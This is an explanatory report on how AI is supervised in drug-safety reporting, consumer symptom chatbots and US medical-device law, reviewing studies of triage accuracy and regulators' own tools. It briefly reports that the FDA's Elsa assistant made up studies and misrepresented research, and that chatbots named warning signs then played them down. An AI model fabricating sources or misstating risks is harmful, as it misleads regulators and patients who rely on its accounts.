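European law puts the duty on the company that holds the licence to sell the medicine. The company must always have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who has to live and work in the EU. This person is responsible for setting up and maintaining the safety system and is the regulators' point of contact at any hour. The company may use a contractor or buy software to process reports, but it remains responsible, so if a vendor's tool loses a report, the company has failed to report it. American law places similar duties on companies but doesn't require them to name such a person.

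A large company may receive hundreds of thousands of reports a year, so the qualified person can't read them all. The role is closest to that of a human in command.

Government inspectors check companies' drug-safety systems. In Europe, national medicines agencies visit companies on a schedule based on risk, or sooner if they have a concern. Inspectors read the master file, in which the company describes its safety system, then pick individual cases and follow each one from the original message to the report that the regulator received. They also interview staff and ask for evidence that the company tested its software. They grade each failing as critical, major or minor, and the company has to submit a plan to fix it. Serious breaches can lead to fines. In the US, investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do similar work. They give the company a written list of problems,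 and the agency can then send a public warning letter.

Inspectors are independent and can see the source documents, so they could catch a tool that changed a nurse's "5 mg" to "50 mg". But they review only a small share of cases, often long after the event. Like the specialist who checked Anna's dose, they also can't trace the information back further than the message.

Existing duties cover AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) finalised a paper on AI in September 2024. CIOMS explains that the paper makes companies responsible for validating their models, monitoring and documenting how well they perform, and including them in the safety system. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks companies to consider how much a decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. However, the draft excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient, and a company could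 argue that this exclusion covers much of its case processing. The company would still have to report on time, but it would have less to prove about its software in advance.

### Which steps AI handles well

In *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, four FDA scientists, Wu, Xu, Dang and Ball, offer a test of whether a task suits AI. They call a task computable if people can define its inputs and outputs, trace how the software got from one to the other, and judge the result by reliable, repeatable criteria. Tasks can be more or less computable, depending partly on how much error they can tolerate.

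Checking a report for the four elements is well suited to automation. So is looking for likely duplicates, which WHO's global database, the FDA and the EMA all do with statistical software. Wu and colleagues cite work in which such tools cut manual effort by up to 60%. Reviewers accepted them readily, partly because the tools compare records much as a person would. For coding, Wu and colleagues cite ALIGN, a system built on language models that lists candidate MedDRA terms and then evaluates its own choice. It was right 87% to 90% of the time, so coders would still have to find and correct the 10% to 13% of terms it got wrong.

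Extracting facts from the narrative is harder. For a pilot study, Wu's team used about 800 FDA reports in which people had marked the safety-relevant concepts. They trained BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on 80% of the reports and tested it on the rest. They also ran the test on Llama-4, a large general-purpose model from Meta, which they gave written instructions but did not train on the task. BioBERT's F1 score was 0.54 and Llama-4's was 0.42. On a separate set of vaccine reports, BioBERT scored 0.53 and Llama-4 scored 0.31.

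As with billing codes, F1 combines precision (how many of the model's answers are right) and recall (how many of the right answers it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the narratives contain 100 concepts and the model marks 100 passages, 54 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.54. The scoring was strict, which can make the result look worse than it is. The model had to mark exactly the right stretch of text, so "swelling of both ankles" could count as wrong if the human had marked only "swelling". F1 also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed concepts, a difference that matters a great deal in drug safety. A model with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.39 scores 0.54, and so does a model with those figures reversed. The first gives staff many false alarms to clear, while the second misses 61% of the concepts.

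The pilot doesn't settle whether small models are better than large ones, because BioBERT had training examples and Llama-4 had none, and stronger general models now exist. Wu's team presents it only as an illustration. The kinds of error are more informative. Llama-4 often invented the start and end positions of passages, which makes it hard for a reviewer to trace a fact back to the narrative. Wu and colleagues therefore favour small models and fixed rules for high-volume steps, and a large model for summaries and reviewers' questions. Summaries carry the same risk of omissions as an AI scribe's notes.

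*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026), a wider review of 83 studies, similarly concluded that models are more reliable at narrow tasks, such as finding reactions in text, than at open-ended judgement. In one study, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.921 at identifying adverse reactions when researchers prompted it to find and correct its own mistakes. That is far higher than any score in the FDA pilot, but the texts and scoring were different. In another study, GPT-4 translated plain-language questions into queries for a safety database. It got 8.3% of them right unaided and 78.3% right when given a document explaining the business context. The remaining errors are a concern because a faulty query can still return a believable number.

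Most of the 83 studies used old data or benchmarks rather than live work. Two reviewers rated each study separately. One judged the evaluation design to be at high risk of bias in 70% of the studies, and the other in 76%. The models' most common fault was raising too many false alarms, particularly about drug interactions. At intake, a false alarm is safer than a missed case, but someone has to read the extra messages.

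### Judging whether the drug was to blame

Causality assessment is the hardest step to automate. Many assessors use the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions whose answers add or subtract points. They rate the drug as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4, and doubtful if it is 0 or less.

Suppose Anna stops taking her tablet and the swelling goes down. The case gets 1 point because earlier reports link the drug to swelling, 2 because the swelling began after she started taking it, 1 because it improved when she stopped, and 1 because her doctor saw it. If heart failure could also explain the swelling, the case loses a point and ends on 4, or "possible". If tests rule out other causes, it gains 2 and ends on 7, or "probable".

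In a recent test, that question about other causes was among the ones language models answered worst. Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, gave 150 reports to models trained on medical text. The best combination of model, instructions and causality scale put 63.3% of the reports in the same category as two human experts. It agreed with them more than 80% of the time on questions such as whether the reaction also appeared with a placebo, which are probably easy because reports seldom contain that information. On timing, other causes and objective evidence, agreement was only 53% to 64%. The models also tended to give firm answers where the experts had written "unknown". When the same model used a WHO method that relies more on narrative judgement, overall agreement fell to 23.3%.

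These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little from the study about the strongest current ones. The human benchmark is also somewhat doubtful. The two experts agreed on every question for all 150 reports, but Wu and colleagues cite research in which human assessors fully agreed in only about 61% of cases on a simpler two-way classification. One of the experts worked for Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, one of the drugs in the sample.

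If experts disagree that often, a reviewer who doubts the model's verdict has no agreed answer to check it against. Wu's team saw a related problem when they tried a language model on a single series of cases. The model and the human reviewers agreed on the clear cases, but in the ambiguous ones the model was more likely than the reviewers to treat the evidence as sufficient for a judgment. Reviewers are also most likely to defer to the software in ambiguous cases.

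### What CIOMS and the regulators ask of companies

CIOMS Working Group XIV published its report on December 4, 2025. By then, 46 organisations had sent more than 1,000 comments on the draft, according to *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025). Regulators and companies wrote the report together, so it is a fair guide to what an inspector might expect, though it isn't law.

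The central advice from CIOMS is to match the checking to the risk, which depends on how much harm an error could do and how heavily the decision relies on the AI's output. A late signal about a drug that millions of people take could do far more damage than a missed duplicate in a huge database. CIOMS suggests that companies start by having people review a high percentage of outputs, then gradually reduce that percentage as measured performance justifies it. If a tool for spotting serious cases starts to miss some, staff could review every case it labelled non-serious until they understand the fault. Companies should also plan for breakdowns, because legal deadlines still apply when the software fails.

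CIOMS says some human oversight is always necessary, and a company that leaves people out of any major process should justify this with a risk assessment and have other safeguards. Staff need the authority to challenge the software, and CIOMS suggests training them on simulated wrong outputs to counter automation bias. It also offers a grid for record-keeping, which Durand's slides reproduce, with seven principles down the side and five stages of a system's life across the top. The company fills in what it did for each principle at each stage.

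The report doesn't say how many cases people should review or what error rate is acceptable. The group left out these details because it expected prescriptive rules to become outdated quickly. As a result, two companies could both follow the report even if one reviews half of its cases and the other reviews 2%.

The ten joint principles that the FDA and the EMA issued in January 2026 are broader still. They apply across the life of a medicine and ask for such things as human-centred design, a clear statement of what the AI is for, and testing in proportion to risk. They aren't binding. Wu and colleagues take them to mean that a company has to fit the technology to its people and policies, and that a good benchmark score doesn't show it has done so.

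This advice is hard to reconcile with one reason companies buy the software. CIOMS expects AI to replace some of the work of drug-safety staff, which may leave a smaller and less experienced workforce. The working group warns on its page that automation driven only by efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add to individual cases. Like doctors, drug-safety specialists may lose the skills they need to check the software.

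### The regulator's own AI

Regulators use AI on the same reports. The FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System on March 11, 2026, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The system is replacing seven databases that handled a total of about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. The FDA says the new system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter.

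The FDA lists "AI-based redaction and digitization tools" among the system's features. These tools remove details that could identify a patient and turn paper or scanned forms into data. They could misread a handwritten dose, making the report wrong, or miss a name, which would identify the patient as soon as the report is public. The FDA doesn't explain in its description of the system who checks these tools, and publishing reports in real time leaves little time for checks.

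Because the FDA publishes the reports, outsiders can check its conclusions. Researchers can search the reports and compare what they find with the agency's list, FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. But they can't compare a published report with the original form. The data also have well-known limits, and users have to go through a disclaimer about them before they reach the dashboard, according to Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS*.

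The FDA introduced Elsa, its internal AI assistant, in June 2025 for tasks that included summarising reports of side effects. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes complaints that the first version made up studies and misrepresented research. On May 6, 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a platform that joins more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Staff used to gather documents and feed them to Elsa, but now Elsa can search the data itself. This saves time but removes an informal check, because employees who only type a question don't know which documents the summary should cover and have to trust that Elsa found them all.

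The main safeguard is that FDA staff verify what Elsa produces. Athni doubts that the agency will always have enough staff to do this, because the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before it began to rehire some. No outside body routinely inspects the FDA's use of Elsa the way the FDA inspects companies. Congress, the courts and government auditors can ask questions afterwards, but they don't compare summaries with the underlying reports.

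Many of the same reports also reach the EMA and WHO's database, where other specialists run their own searches, so one agency may find a signal that another has missed. But most of the reports a company receives reach these agencies only through that company. If it doesn't recognise that a message describes a side effect, none of them will see it.

### Reports that never enter the system

There is a strong case that this is the best-supervised layer for reports that get past intake, but rejected reports are much harder to supervise. Suppose a company's software screens 100,000 messages, of which 2,000 describe a side effect. It catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Staff read the 11,700 flagged messages and soon notice the false alarms. The software discards the other 88,300, including 100 real reports. If an auditor reads 500 of the discarded messages at random, there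 is a 57% chance that none is a real report. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 2,650.

People also fail to assess some reports. In 2012 the EMA announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports that Roche had collected through an American patient-support programme and never assessed as possible side effects. They included 15,161 deaths, which may have been due to the patients' illnesses, and the EMA later concluded that the failings had not changed the balance of benefit and risk for any of the medicines. The inspectors could find these reports only because they were still on file, so inspection would not work if a company let its software delete the reports it rejected.

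The effect of losing reports depends on which ones are lost. If the software drops 5% of all reports at random, the database keeps 19 severe headaches among 950 reports about Anna's tablet, and the ratio is still 4. But if the software mistakes the headaches for a symptom of high blood pressure, the condition the tablet treats, and drops 15 of the 20, only 5 remain among 985 reports. That is 0.5%, the same share as for other medicines, so the signal disappears. New side effects, which the system is mainly meant to find, are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because nobody can train software on examples of a reaction that hasn't been described yet.

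A company can test its filter more directly by planting known reports among the incoming messages. If the filter really catches 95% of reports, it will miss about ten of 200 planted ones, and staff can look for what those ten have in common. For rare events, CIOMS similarly recommends adding extra examples to the test data. The method is cheap, but it only covers the kinds of report that somebody thought to plant.

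Many more reactions are missed before any software is involved. Hazell and Shakir, who reviewed 37 studies in 2006, found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, 1,000 reactions lead to 60 reports, and a filter that catches 95% of them passes on 57. AI might therefore do more good by finding some of the missing 940 than harm by losing three. In the review by Kim and colleagues, 26 of the studies already looked for side effects in clinical notes and other patient records. But such a search can only find what the notes contain. If an AI scribe leaves out a patient's passing remark about swollen ankles, the drug company and its inspectors won't know there was anything to report.

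## How well do chatbots judge symptoms for the public?

Chatbots usually name the right illness when they get a full description, but they are less reliable at judging how soon someone needs care. In a randomised study from Oxford, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or other sources of their choice. The best-known figure, that ChatGPT Health underestimates the urgency of 52% of emergencies, comes from four written cases and depends heavily on the format of the test. Trials with real patients have had encouraging results for diagnosis, but they have hardly tested whether chatbots recognise emergencies.

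### From symptom checkers to chatbots

Online symptom checkers are older than language models. A typical one asks the user to pick a symptom from a list, then asks questions its designers wrote in advance. If Anna, the invented patient with the new blood-pressure tablet, picked "swollen ankles", it might ask whether she was short of breath and whether one leg was worse than the other. The software then applies fixed rules or a table of probabilities to her answers and shows some possible conditions and a level of urgency. The same answers always give the same result, so a doctor can go through the rules and find a faulty one. But users have to fit their complaint into the listed options, and *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that put the diagnostic accuracy of these tools at 20% to 40%.

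A chatbot accepts whatever the user types, so Anna could mention her tablet, her mother's heart trouble and a recent long flight in a single message. It doesn't follow a fixed list of questions, so it might not ask about breathlessness, and it may give different advice to someone who describes the same swelling in other words. With most consumer chatbots, the user also leads the conversation, whereas a symptom checker leads the interview as a doctor would.

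ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026, invites users to upload their medical records and data from health apps, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. App data can include readings from a watch or other wearable device. This could help people who don't remember their test results or the names of their medicines, but any errors in the record are uploaded too. If Anna had connected her records instead of typing in the dose from her visit note, the chatbot could have relied on the scribe's mistake without her ever seeing it.

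The first release of ChatGPT Health reached a small group of users and excluded the EU, Switzerland and the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* gives the product about 40 million daily users, but that figure must refer to ChatGPT as a whole, because Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported it two days before the launch. So most people who asked OpenAI's software about a symptom in early 2026 were using the ordinary chatbot.

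### The ChatGPT Health study

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses.

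Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three doctors had already set the right answers using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

In cases with only one correct letter, ChatGPT Health did best with moderately urgent problems, getting 93.0% of B cases and 76.9% of C cases right. It was right in only 48.4% of the 64 emergency responses, and in the other 33 it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was right in only 35.2% of cases suited to home care and told the other patients to see a doctor, though it sent none to the emergency department. When home-care patients supplied only symptoms and history, it told just 3 in 64 to stay at home. Most people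 who ask about a new symptom have no test results to supply, so its errors could lead to unnecessary appointments more often than to missed emergencies.

The emergencies were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables show that ChatGPT Health rated the case as less urgent than it was in 28 of 32 responses about asthma and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. It often mentioned the danger in its explanation and then discounted it. In one response, it called the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but still advised against rushing to hospital, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.

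Reassurance from friends or family changed the advice in some borderline cases, although nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the doctors accepted. Race and sex had no significant effect overall, but the study was too small to rule one out. When ketoacidosis patients supplied test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of the eight Black patients and one of the eight white patients.

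The team also tested a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For a man who was thinking about a specific method, the banner appeared all 16 times when he described only his symptoms, but never when he added normal blood test results. This is a clear fault, because those results have no bearing on his risk. ChatGPT Health did advise him to get professional help within 24 to 48 hours, with or without the banner. Ramaswamy's team call the pattern of banners inverted, because the banner appeared more reliably for some people who had no method in mind. "Erratic" is a safer description, since 39 of the 41 banners came from just two of the seven scenarios.

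### Four vignettes and a change of format

The 52% figure comes from only four vignettes, one asthma case and one ketoacidosis case in two versions each. The 16 variants of each vignette differ only in details that mostly left the answer unchanged, so the 64 responses amount to far fewer than 64 independent tests. One of the journal's reviewers made the same objection in the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper.

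During the review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in real life.

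Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the 60 vignettes, without the variants, through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wanted to know how much the results depended on the original format, which required a single-letter answer and didn't let the model ask questions. They rewrote the cases in everyday language, let the models answer freely, or did both. Two AI judges turned the free-text answers into letters.

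| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Everyday language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Everyday language | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage of the four emergencies tripled between the original format and free text in everyday language. The judges scored every under-triaged free-text answer as a C. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the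 contingency plan, so they chose C, which counts as under-triage. A doctor who reviewed two of the free-text answers to these emergency cases, without knowing their scores, considered both appropriate and safe.

That doesn't make the free-text advice as good as sending the patient straight to hospital. The advice works only if the patient owns a meter, uses it and acts on the reading, and "today" could mean the last appointment of the afternoon. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of scoring from real changes in the advice, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. The format can also push results in the other direction. In an earlier test with the researchers' own asthma case, three models chose the emergency department 0% to 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter, and every time in free text. In the first version of the paper, the researchers concluded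 that natural conversation rescues triage, but they dropped that claim after the larger test.

Fraile Navarro's team did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They showed that 52% isn't a stable measure of how well language models triage, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's product is safe. Several of the original findings remain. In their reply, the team didn't examine the suicide banner or give any reason to doubt that ChatGPT Health sends too many people with minor problems to a doctor. They also didn't explain why, in the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department for 11 variants of the patient and a later visit for the other five, given the same blood results.

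The asthma case without test results is still disputed. ChatGPT Health under-triaged it 15 times out of 16, and the six other models under-triaged it more than half the time in every format. Either all these models share a weakness, or the answer key is too strict. Ramaswamy's three doctors based the key on asthma guidelines, and the paper says no experienced clinician would delay in such cases. The doctor who audited the reply thought a patient who could still speak in full sentences did not clearly need an emergency department.

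OpenAI also objected to the test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that people are meant to answer the chatbot's follow-up questions, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release. The reply partly supports this objection. In free text, 60% of the models' answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a question. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a product that misses emergencies in clear, complete descriptions is unlikely to do better with the partial ones patients write.

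Nobody in this dispute has tested a whole conversation. Fraile Navarro's team suggest doing so with scripted patient answers, so that every model gets the same facts in reply to its questions. A fair test would also need many more emergencies. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, wrote 50 vignettes for urological emergencies alone, some with misleading clues.

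### What happened when people did the asking

In the Oxford study, members of the public had to question the chatbot themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants imagined they were the patient, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three randomly assigned groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

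When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People using the same models did worse on both, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

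A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 95% when the models were tested alone. Users often left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

Many people also failed to use a correct suggestion once they had it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

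Tests without human users would have missed most of these problems. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did, and it often made mistakes on different scenarios. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people would do with a chatbot's help. Some models scored above 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of their human users identified. A developer who relies on either kind of test may release a chatbot without knowing how well people can use it.

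The participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25 for reading about somebody else's symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more. The paper came out in February 2026, but the team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the results describe chatbots from more than two years ago. Newer models score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this will necessarily help real users, who may still fail to mention important symptoms.

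### Newer models and real patients

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 answers to respiratory questions from each of three more recent chatbots. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among each model's 50 answers about high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These figures aren't comparable with the 52% because the cases and scoring differed. They suggest that the best current models handle most written emergencies correctly and that the choice of chatbot matters. But the questions again came from researchers rather than patients, who might leave out details.

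A model could solve part of the problem by asking better questions, and the Google study SymptomAI tested this. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. In the other four, the model interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses, and these versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A fixed set of standard medical questions worked about as well as questions the model made up as it went, so a chatbot may do better by borrowing the fixed questions of the old symptom checkers, which were their most useful feature.

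Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot with doctors. In 517 cases, doctors read the conversation and listed five possible diagnoses. The chatbot's list included the patient's actual diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' lists did. But the doctors couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, as they would in a normal appointment. The "actual" diagnosis was whatever participants reported hearing from a clinician, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported one. The study offers a remedy for incomplete descriptions, but it has a larger limitation for the public: it measured whether the right diagnosis was on the list, not whether users understood how urgent it was or what they did next.

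Google has also tested a chatbot called AMIE on patients who were about to see a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed to be in danger, but none had to. The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's record eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 visits.

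This is good evidence that a chatbot can interview patients under supervision, but it is little evidence of how well one would advise people at home. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant women and anyone with a mental health complaint. The trial therefore couldn't show whether AMIE recognises an emergency. It also had no comparison group. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean many dangerous conversations in a product with millions of users.

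Some evidence suggests that AI can help people decide whether to seek care. Cheng (2026), in *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which people who assessed their symptoms with an AI platform became less uncertain and used health care more appropriately. The platform was built for assessing symptoms, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot that relies on the user to direct the conversation. AAFP considers chatbots helpful for less risky tasks, such as translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. A doctor is more likely to see an error in those tasks before it does harm.

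The trial still needed would randomly assign people with new symptoms to use a current chatbot or their usual sources, include enough emergencies for meaningful results, and track what everyone did. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who works on patient safety at a San Francisco hospital, also considers real-world triage the decisive test and thinks human clinicians are still better at it.

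### The user as the only reader

People often consult a chatbot before involving a professional. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. Most doctors' surgeries are closed then, and someone who wants a second opinion may have to choose between a phone line and the emergency department.

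In some ways the user is well placed to check the advice. Anna reads every reply before acting on it, can ignore it, and wants it to be right more than anyone else does. She can also examine her own ankles. But she lacks the medical knowledge to tell good advice from bad. When her chatbot says that swelling is a well-known effect of her tablet and can wait, she can't tell whether it has ruled out heart failure or failed to check for it. To find out, she would have to know already that breathlessness when lying flat is a warning sign, which is the kind of knowledge that might have made asking unnecessary.

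The tone of the reply doesn't help the user either. One Oxford participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The explanations in the asthma case were even harder for a layperson to judge, because they correctly named the warning sign before playing it down. A doctor might notice that the advice didn't follow from the explanation, but a frightened patient could easily take the medical detail as a sign of competence. Bean's team did see some users redirect the conversation after the chatbot had made a mistake, usually a sign that the reply conflicted with something they already knew.

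Asking a second chatbot is a weak check if both make the same mistakes, as the asthma results suggest they might. A nurse on a telephone advice line is a better check, but people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford or reach a professional may not have that option.

No one routinely learns from the errors users miss, either. If Anna waits and her heart failure gets worse, the hospital will record the heart failure but has no particular reason to ask about the chatbot. The chatbot's maker may still have the conversation, but it won't know what happened to her unless she tells the chatbot later.

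## When does a medical device regulator examine the software itself?

A medical device regulator examines software only if the software counts as a medical device, which depends on what it is for, not how it works. In the United States, device law mostly doesn't cover AI scribes and billing tools, and it doesn't cover many tools that advise doctors. It does cover a chatbot whose maker claims it can diagnose disease. The FDA relaxed some of its policies in January 2026 and in August asked the public how it should regulate generative AI, but it has not proposed any rules. A review before release can find common errors in the version the maker submits, but it can't show how the next version will behave.

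### Intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, AI is a medical device if it is intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Suppose two companies build apps on the same language model. One turns doctors' letters into plain English, and the other tells people with swollen ankles whether they have heart failure. Only the second is clearly a device, even if a user could paste the same symptoms into the first and get the same answer.

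The FDA determines a product's intended use mainly from the maker's claims, labels and advertising, though it can also consider how the product is designed and sold. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Hall Render, therefore advises companies to consider the output people realistically get from their software as well as what the companies say about it.

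Devices fall into three classes, for low, moderate and high risk. Most low-risk devices go on sale without a review. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. High-risk devices generally need clinical evidence of their own. Makers also have duties after release, such as reporting deaths and serious injuries. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that software the law excludes from the definition of a device is exempt from the requirements both before and after release. The FDA doesn't test it, and its maker doesn't have to tell the agency when it goes wrong.

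### What American law leaves out

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One is administrative software, which includes software for billing, claims and appointments. Another is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. The Act also excludes some clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician recommendations about a patient. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

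1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it, in the words of the Act that Hooper Lundy quotes.

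The requirement for independent review applies to the product's purpose and design, not to how doctors use it. A tool could meet it by showing the guideline and test results behind its advice, even if the doctor never opens them. Experiments have found that clinicians often accept wrong advice that comes with a source. A doctor can check a quotation from a guideline, but a language model's explanation of its own reasoning is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

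### What the FDA changed on January 6, 2026

The FDA issued two revised guidances that day, one on decision support and one on wellness products. The agency uses guidance to tell companies how it interprets and enforces the law, but guidance can't change the law.

The most important change concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a tool had to offer a list of options to stay outside the definition of a device. The agency now says it will choose not to enforce the rules ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the tool meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) both note that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate."

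Suppose a tool tells Anna's doctor to order a particular blood test for heart failure because her ankles are swollen. If a good doctor could reasonably start with an ultrasound of the heart instead, the policy doesn't cover a tool that names only the blood test. But deciding whether there is only one reasonable option takes clinical judgement, and the company that makes the tool decides first, even though it benefits from concluding that there is.

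The FDA also no longer treats urgency as a reason for a tool to fail the condition on recommendations, according to the National Law Review. The publication finds the new guidance ironic because the agency had defended some of its older positions a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. Urgency still matters for independent review, because a doctor with two minutes to treat a stroke has little time to read the sources.

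National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA indicated it will not focus on wellness products that measure things such as blood glucose. The policy is for low-risk products that make no claims about disease. A wristband that estimates blood pressure to encourage exercise may therefore go on sale without review, but it needs review if its maker says it detects high blood pressure. If Anna's chatbot reads figures from a wristband sold only to encourage exercise, it is relying on a measurement that no regulator has checked.

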